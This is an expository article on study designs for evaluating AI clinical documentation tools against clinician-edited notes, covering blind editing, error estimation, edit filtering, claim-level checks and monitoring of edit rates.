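There is some evidence that clinicians keep a draft's wording on its merits. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, clinicians used the AI draft as a template in only 58% of cases. When physicians kept more than a tenth of the draft, the ROUGE-1 score between the draft and the final message was 0.86. Since clinicians often discarded the drafts, they presumably kept the others because they found them useful. The Seoul raters preferred the drafts to the manual notes on everything except conciseness, so the physicians there may have kept the software's sentences because they were better than their own.

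But a clinician can accept a sentence that they would never have written, as the 160-word replies show. A clinician can also accept a draft and be unduly influenced by it. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) studied nine eye doctors who answered questions about cataract surgery. They found that the AI drafts were generally accurate and that the doctors showed automation bias.

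Facts missing from the draft could help separate the two explanations. In Seoul, the six drafts with omissions corresponded to 36 manual notes, of which 21 lacked the same item and 15 included it. The audit compared these omissions only with the manual notes, not with the edited ones. If about 15 of the 36 edited notes also included the item, the physicians put back what they would have written anyway, and the draft had little influence on what they included. If only two or three did, the draft led physicians to leave out things they considered worth recording when they wrote notes manually.

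Another test would be to randomly assign clinicians different but equally sound drafts of the same visit. If the edited notes end up alike, they reflect the clinicians' own standards, but if longer drafts lead to longer notes, the standard depends on the draft. At New York University, the AI and physician summaries were closer in length after editing but not equal, although the two versions also differed in other ways.

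Researchers can also check whether the AI text left a detectable trace in the notes. In the randomized trial *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, some doctors saw an AI report on the patient and others didn't. A program used to tell the two groups' notes apart did about as well as chance. The researchers call this "compelling evidence" that doctors hadn't simply adopted the AI content, but that is a strong conclusion to draw from one program's failure to find a difference. The doctors who saw a report also wrote their own notes, so the result may not apply to doctors who edit a draft.

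The same check on the Seoul notes would very likely find a trace of the drafts, because most of the edited notes were so close to them. To find out whether that trace did any harm, someone would also have to compare the edited and manual notes with the patient's record and see whether the facts that differ are true and worth including.

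## Study designs that make edited notes a better reference

Evaluators can reduce most of the faults of edited notes by setting up their own study instead of collecting whatever notes a clinic produces, though no single remedy addresses all of them.

| Fault | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The draft shapes the edited note | Clinicians edit every system's draft without knowing who wrote it | A separate set of edits for each system |
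| Editors miss errors | Several editors work with the source, and someone settles their disagreements | Many hours of clinicians' time |
| Some edits aren't corrections | Software tags each edit and undoes the unwanted ones | The software undoes some real corrections too |
| Text metrics overlook serious errors | Reviewers check each claim against the edited note and the source | Dependence on AI judges, or more clinician time |

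### Blind editing of every draft

A reference edited from one system's draft favours that system. To avoid this, clinicians can edit every system's draft, and the evaluator can score each draft only against its own edited version. In the invented comparison of two scribes that each got one dose wrong, the drafts would then correctly tie, each with an edit rate of 7%.

Comparing three AI scribes on 100 visits would require editing 300 drafts. Ideally, no clinician edits two drafts of the same visit, because an error noticed in one is easier to find in the other. But if each scribe had its own editors, one editor who makes many changes could make that scribe look worse. A study can avoid both problems by rotating the editors so that each edits only one draft per visit and works on every scribe's drafts equally often.

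The New York University study by Small and colleagues is the closest example on hospital records, although it compared one AI system with physicians. The researchers randomly selected general medicine admissions from December 2023 lasting four to eight days. The same resident edited the AI summary and the physician's summary without knowing which was which, and had to make both complete, concise, cohesive and free of invented content.

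The physicians' summaries provide a baseline that most studies of editing lack. The residents changed almost a third of the characters in the AI summaries and even more in the physicians' summaries, so much of the editing was evidently the kind they would do to any summary they were asked to improve.

In the senior doctors' ratings of the edited versions, positive numbers favour the summaries that began as AI drafts:

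| Quality of the edited summary | Average difference | Could be chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Complete (10-point scale) | +3.00 | No |
| Concise (10-point scale) | −1.02 | Yes |
| Cohesive (10-point scale) | +0.70 | Yes |
| Free of invented content (10-point scale) | −0.98 | No |
| Total (40-point scale) | +1.70 | Yes |

The totals are similar because each point gained for completeness cancels a point lost for invented content. A hospital worried mainly about false statements can use the fourth row instead of the total.

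Because the same resident edited both versions of each summary, they could carry facts from one to the other, which probably made the edited versions more alike. The residents also didn't know the patients. In *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries*, a commentary on the study, Subramanian and Rosner (2025) suggest that ten minutes with an unfamiliar patient's record may not have been enough to detect subtle errors. They still consider some time limit essential, because clinicians work under one too.

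A three-minute limit on editing is realistic for studying what a busy doctor would sign, but it only makes the edited note a worse reference for scoring drafts.

### Finding the errors that editors miss

Editors need a draft's source to check it properly. At New York University, the software's vendor added links from statements in the AI drafts to the notes they came from, according to Subramanian and Rosner. Links like these save editors from searching the notes for each statement, but they don't help editors find facts that the draft left out. In a blind study, the links would also reveal which summaries an AI system had written, so researchers would have to remove them or add similar links to the physicians' summaries.

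Studies of clinic visits have to keep a record of the conversation. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, a Melbourne study, did this and also excluded the first week, when doctors were still learning the software and a vendor representative was there to help. Neither step needs extra work from doctors, though the hospital has to store sensitive conversations securely.

If two editors check the same notes, the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of how many errors both missed:

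> estimated total = (errors found by the first editor × errors found by the second) / errors found by both

In the study of dictated notes, two annotators found 329 errors between them, and both found 171 of these. That is an average of 250 each. If each found exactly 250, the estimated total is 250 × 250 / 171, or about 365, so each annotator caught about 68% of the errors and neither found the remaining 36 or so. The true total is probably higher, because the formula assumes that all errors are equally easy to find.

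Researchers can also plant known errors in some of the drafts and count how many the editors correct. If editors correct six of every ten planted errors, an average of 1.2 corrections per note suggests about two errors per draft. This works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones, and for safety, the study's notes should never enter a patient's record.

Someone then has to decide which of the disputed edits are right, and clinicians may not agree on this either. Fox and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which ten clinicians judged whether suspected documentation errors were genuine. Their agreement was only 0.24, where 1 is perfect.

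Clinicians may also be too ready to accept an error that someone else has flagged. When Fox and colleagues had AI models review suspected errors in scribes' notes, a physician on the research team upheld 20 of the 21 errors that the models had confirmed, but also all nine that they had rejected. In another sample, an independent clinician upheld all 12 confirmed errors and all four rejected ones. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that the clinicians may have accepted whatever they were asked to check. Adding statements known to be correct to the set that clinicians check would help to test this.

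All this takes a lot of time. In the experiments by Jeong and colleagues, nurse practitioners took 22.5 hours to make 75 judgements about single edits, or 18 minutes per judgement. At that rate, three reviewers each judging five edits in each of 100 notes would need 450 hours in total.

### Undoing edits that aren't corrections

Even careful editors add facts from outside the source and rewrite sentences they dislike. To find such changes, Jeong and colleagues give the draft, the edited note and the source to a tagging program based on GPT-5.5, which labels each atomic edit along the three axes described earlier. They then undo the unwanted edits by deleting what the editor added, restoring what the editor cut, or putting the draft's wording back.

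With perfect tagging, this would happen to the four invented notes:

| Editor | Original edit rate | After undoing ungrounded and personal edits |
|---|---|---|
| A: corrects both errors | 13% | 13% |
| B: only abbreviates | 54% | 0% |
| C: adds a blood test | 17% | 0% |
| D: changes nothing | 0% | 0% |

Filtering removes the draft's penalties for Editor B's abbreviations and Editor C's blood test. But the draft now appears error-free in three of the four comparisons, because filtering can't add a correction that the editor didn't make.

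In practice, the tagging program's agreement with experts was 75% on clinical content, 78% on grounding (for one model's drafts) and only 52% on personal style.

Jeong and colleagues designed the filter for training models, so they tested it for that use, with their simulated edits for 5,821 hospital admissions in MIMIC-III. The added details came from real clinicians' summaries, but GPT-5.5 did the editing.

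Training on the unfiltered edited summaries made three small models less faithful to the patients' records. When the researchers undid the edits that the records didn't support before training, the models kept much of their gain in agreement with clinicians' summaries and lost little or no faithfulness. The more of these edits the researchers undid, the more faithful the models became, while the gain in agreement hardly changed. The main findings largely held when a model from another company, Claude Opus 4.8, did the filtering.

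Nurse practitioners compared the trained models' summaries with the original models' for ten patients. The model trained with only ungrounded edits undone wrote a summary at least as well supported by the record as the original model's for nine patients. When personal edits were undone too, this was true for only six, although for five of those the trained model's summary was better supported. Ten patients are too few to show which filter is better, but there is little reason to undo personal edits when the program identifies them about as well as chance.

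For evaluation, even 78% accuracy may be too low. In Melbourne, the transcript contained the information behind 83% of the doctors' additions. Suppose a hospital has 100 such additions and its tagging program is right about 78% of each kind:

| | Additions | Undone by the filter |
|---|---|---|
| In the transcript | 83 | 18 |
| Not in the transcript | 17 | 13 |

The filter would undo more supported additions than unsupported ones, and the draft would not be penalized for 18 facts it left out. The filter worked better in the training experiment partly because the simulated edits included much more unsupported material. An evaluator could instead have a clinician check the 31 additions that the filter would undo, which is much less work than checking all 100.

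### Checking one claim at a time

Instead of comparing words, evaluators can split a note into *claims*, single statements that are either right or wrong, and check them in two directions:

> coverage = claims in the edited note that the draft also makes / all claims in the edited note
>
> support = claims in the draft that the source backs / all claims in the draft

The invented draft contains five claims: the patient denies chest pain, takes metformin, takes 500 mg per dose, takes it twice daily, and has knee pain due to osteoarthritis. The visit supports three of them.

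| Editor | Coverage | Support |
|---|---|---|
| A: corrects both errors | 60% | 60% |
| B: only abbreviates | 100% | 60% |
| C: adds a blood test | 83% | 60% |
| D: changes nothing | 100% | 60% |

Support is the same in every row because it doesn't depend on the edited note, so Editor D can't hide the draft's errors by overlooking them. Abbreviations no longer affect the scores. The blood test still lowers coverage unless the evaluator first removes claims that the source doesn't support.

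Neither measure is enough alone. A scribe could get perfect support by writing almost nothing, and could raise its coverage by guessing what doctors usually add. The percentages also depend on how the evaluator splits the text into claims. If the whole metformin sentence counts as one claim, support falls from 60% to 33%.

Jeong and colleagues used several tools of this kind. DocLens matches the claims in an AI summary with those in a clinician's summary, and an adapted version checks claims against the patient's earlier notes. MEDCON is simpler because it counts only shared medical concepts, but it is likely to miss the difference between "denies chest pain" and "reports chest pain", since both mention the same concept.

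VeriFact checks each statement in a hospital summary against the patient's record. Fox and colleagues report that its best version agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of statements. Even at that rate, a note with 30 claims would have about two disputed verdicts. VeriFact checks only what a summary contains, and AI judges are much worse at detecting omissions.

MedVAL, a method from Stanford University, evaluates a text against its source without a reference note. In *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models*, Aali, Bikia and colleagues (2025) had one AI model write medical texts both normally and with deliberate errors of a chosen severity. A second model graded the errors, and the researchers kept only the examples whose grades closely matched the intended severity. They then trained other models on these examples without needing doctors to label them.

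Twelve physicians graded 840 other AI-written texts. For most of these, the researchers had asked a model to include errors. Training raised the models' average F1 score for classifying texts as safe or unsafe from 0.66 to 0.83. Most of the gain came from small models. After training, GPT-4o flagged fewer safe texts as unsafe, but it also caught fewer of the unsafe texts, 79% instead of 84%.

Results for visit notes were mixed. The researchers used 85 assessments and plans based on *ACI-BENCH* conversations to score how well models assigned four levels of risk. GPT-4o's score improved from 0.62 to 0.67, but the score of the small model the team released publicly fell from 0.55 to 0.49.

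The test also contained far more unsafe texts than a hospital should expect. If 50 of 1,000 notes were unsafe, the trained GPT-4o would catch about 40 of them, but it would also flag about 89 safe notes. More than two thirds of its warnings would be false. Newer models may do better, but false alarms will outnumber correct warnings whenever unsafe notes are rare and the judge isn't extremely accurate.

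### A source-checked count of three scribes

In *One note in three*, Fox and colleagues used no reference notes. An AI model searched each of the 565 notes twelve times, eleven of them for one particular kind of failure. The searches produced 13,678 suspected errors, of which the model rated 5,898 important enough to pursue. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each of these using the transcript, and a third settled disagreements. This left 618 suspected errors. Several searches often found the same problem, so the researchers estimate that these represent about 265 distinct errors.

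No clinician's editing habits can affect this count, but the reviewing models can. In a sample of 115 notes, one of the two models would have found an error in 28% of notes if it had worked alone, and the other in 55%, although both had the same strict instruction. The instruction also favoured some kinds of error over others:

| Suspected error | Share confirmed |
|---|---|
| Wrong dose or measurement | 32.2% |
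| Invented content | 24.6% |
| Missing fact | 6.1% |
| Plan or possibility recorded as done or definite | 4.5% |

Reviewers can check a dose against the transcript, but deciding whether a missing fact belonged in the note takes judgement. The reviewers could not count an omission as an error if they could reasonably defend it, so a strict count probably understates omissions.

The study also shows how hard it is to rank scribes fairly. One scribe had a confirmed error in 21% of its notes, and the other two in 40% and 42%, but the first worked from written transcripts and the others from audio. None had a patient record, which might have prevented invented identities and dates. Excluding those errors lowers the overall share of notes with an error from 31.3% to 24.8% and changes which scribe has the highest share.

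Fox and colleagues have released their instructions and software, so a hospital that keeps transcripts could repeat the count on its own scribe. Simpler checks can also be useful, such as the test with simulated visits described in SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026). Of the 20 Ontario-approved scribes tested, 12 recorded a different drug from the one prescribed, an error that is easy to verify without an edited note.

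### Predicting edits from an independent reply

Researchers can also avoid the draft's influence by having a clinician write independently, then estimating how much the clinician would have had to change the draft. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) do this for replies to patients' messages with a method called EditJudge.

EditJudge splits the clinician's own reply into sentences, and a small language model checks the AI draft for content that matches each one. Content in the reply with no match in the draft counts as an expected addition, and any remaining content in the draft counts as an expected deletion. The model agreed with human annotators 96% of the time.

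The best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with instructions about what good replies contain, produced drafts that included 43% of what the clinician wrote (recall 0.43), but 80% of each draft matched nothing in the clinician's reply (precision 0.20). Seegmiller and colleagues interpret the average F1 score of 0.26 as a 26% reduction in editing. This is doubtful because F1 doesn't measure time or effort, and deleting a sentence is usually much quicker than writing one.

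The most useful number for comparison is the score of a draft written by a human. For each of 40 messages, the researchers collected replies from three clinicians and treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another. The average score was only 0.24, so an AI draft that scores 0.26 does about as well as a colleague's reply, and the score is not evidence that the draft is poor. Studies that score drafts against independent notes need the same comparison, which means paying at least two clinicians to document some of the same visits.

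When EditJudge compared only the general purpose of sentences, such as reassurance or questions about symptoms, the scores rose to 0.64 for Gemini and 0.62 for clinicians. Clinicians evidently agree more on what kinds of sentences to write than on the details.

EditJudge measures how far an AI draft is from one clinician's independent reply. This is useful, but it doesn't predict how much clinicians would edit the draft. Using it that way assumes they would edit until the draft matched what they would have written themselves, and they often don't. For example, physicians have kept AI replies to patients that were far longer than their own. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) presents the EditJudge results as a warning about extra work, but nobody in the study edited an AI draft.

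### Monitoring edits over time

A hospital monitoring one scribe doesn't have the resources to use most of these methods on every note. Jeong and colleagues cite a method that needs fewer resources, from *A Framework to Monitor Editing of Artificial Intelligence-Generated Medical Documentation*, a 2026 medRxiv preprint by Augusto Garcia-Agundez and colleagues. The method tracks how much edited notes differ from their drafts in wording, meaning and clinical content. These measurements can indicate that a note contains clinically meaningful edits, but not what the clinician changed.

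Edits would be easier to interpret if studies reported figures for each section of the note separately. The April 2026 workshop file that contains Lee's *AI in Clinical Practice* also has slides by Jinoos Yazdany, who directs AI monitoring at the University of California, San Francisco. Her slides refer to work by Garcia-Agundez and colleagues on whether editing changes over time, and show the history separately from the assessment and plan (A&P). One slide includes the remark "I do not use the scribe A&P at all". If many doctors discard that section, its edit rate describes only the drafts that other doctors kept.

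Note length is worth charting separately, since clinicians may accept longer drafts without editing them more. According to Yazdany's slides, the average progress note grew by about 5%, from 5,683 to 5,961 characters. The Coalition for Health AI's *Testing and Evaluation Framework* recommends treating length as a possible sign of lower quality, because longer notes take more effort to review and can bury important information. It also advises hospitals to base their warning thresholds on local data and to revise them as tool use and patient mix change.

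None of these figures can show whether the edit rate is falling because the drafts are better or because doctors are checking them less carefully. To find out, the hospital has to check a random sample of drafts, including unedited ones, against their sources. If the edit rate falls but the error rate in the sample doesn't, the doctors are probably checking less carefully.

The sample needs to be fairly large. If 31% of 50 drafts contain an error, the true share could be from about 18% to 44%. With 200 drafts, the range is about 25% to 37%, which is narrow enough to detect a large change but not a small one.

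### What a study should report

Readers can judge a study based on edited notes only if it reports how the edits came about:

- **Who edited.** The study should state whether the editors had treated the patients, how many there were, and how many notes each one edited. An average from three doctors may mostly reflect one doctor's habits.
- **What source they had.** An editor with the recording can correct a misheard dose. An editor with only the draft can at best notice that it looks odd.
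- **How long they had, and what they were told to do.** "Correct the errors" and "improve the note" lead to different edits of the same draft.
- **Whose draft they started from.** This includes the software version and whether the editors knew that an AI system had written the text. If the study compares several systems, it should give the results for each system's own edited drafts.
- **How many drafts they left unedited.** Drafts that clinicians discarded or replaced entirely should be counted separately, because a missing edit and a complete rewrite can both distort the average.
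- **How many errors there were at each level of severity, before and after editing.** The count should come from a check against the source, with the reviewers' instructions published. An edit rate of 10% could mean a shorter introduction or a corrected overdose.
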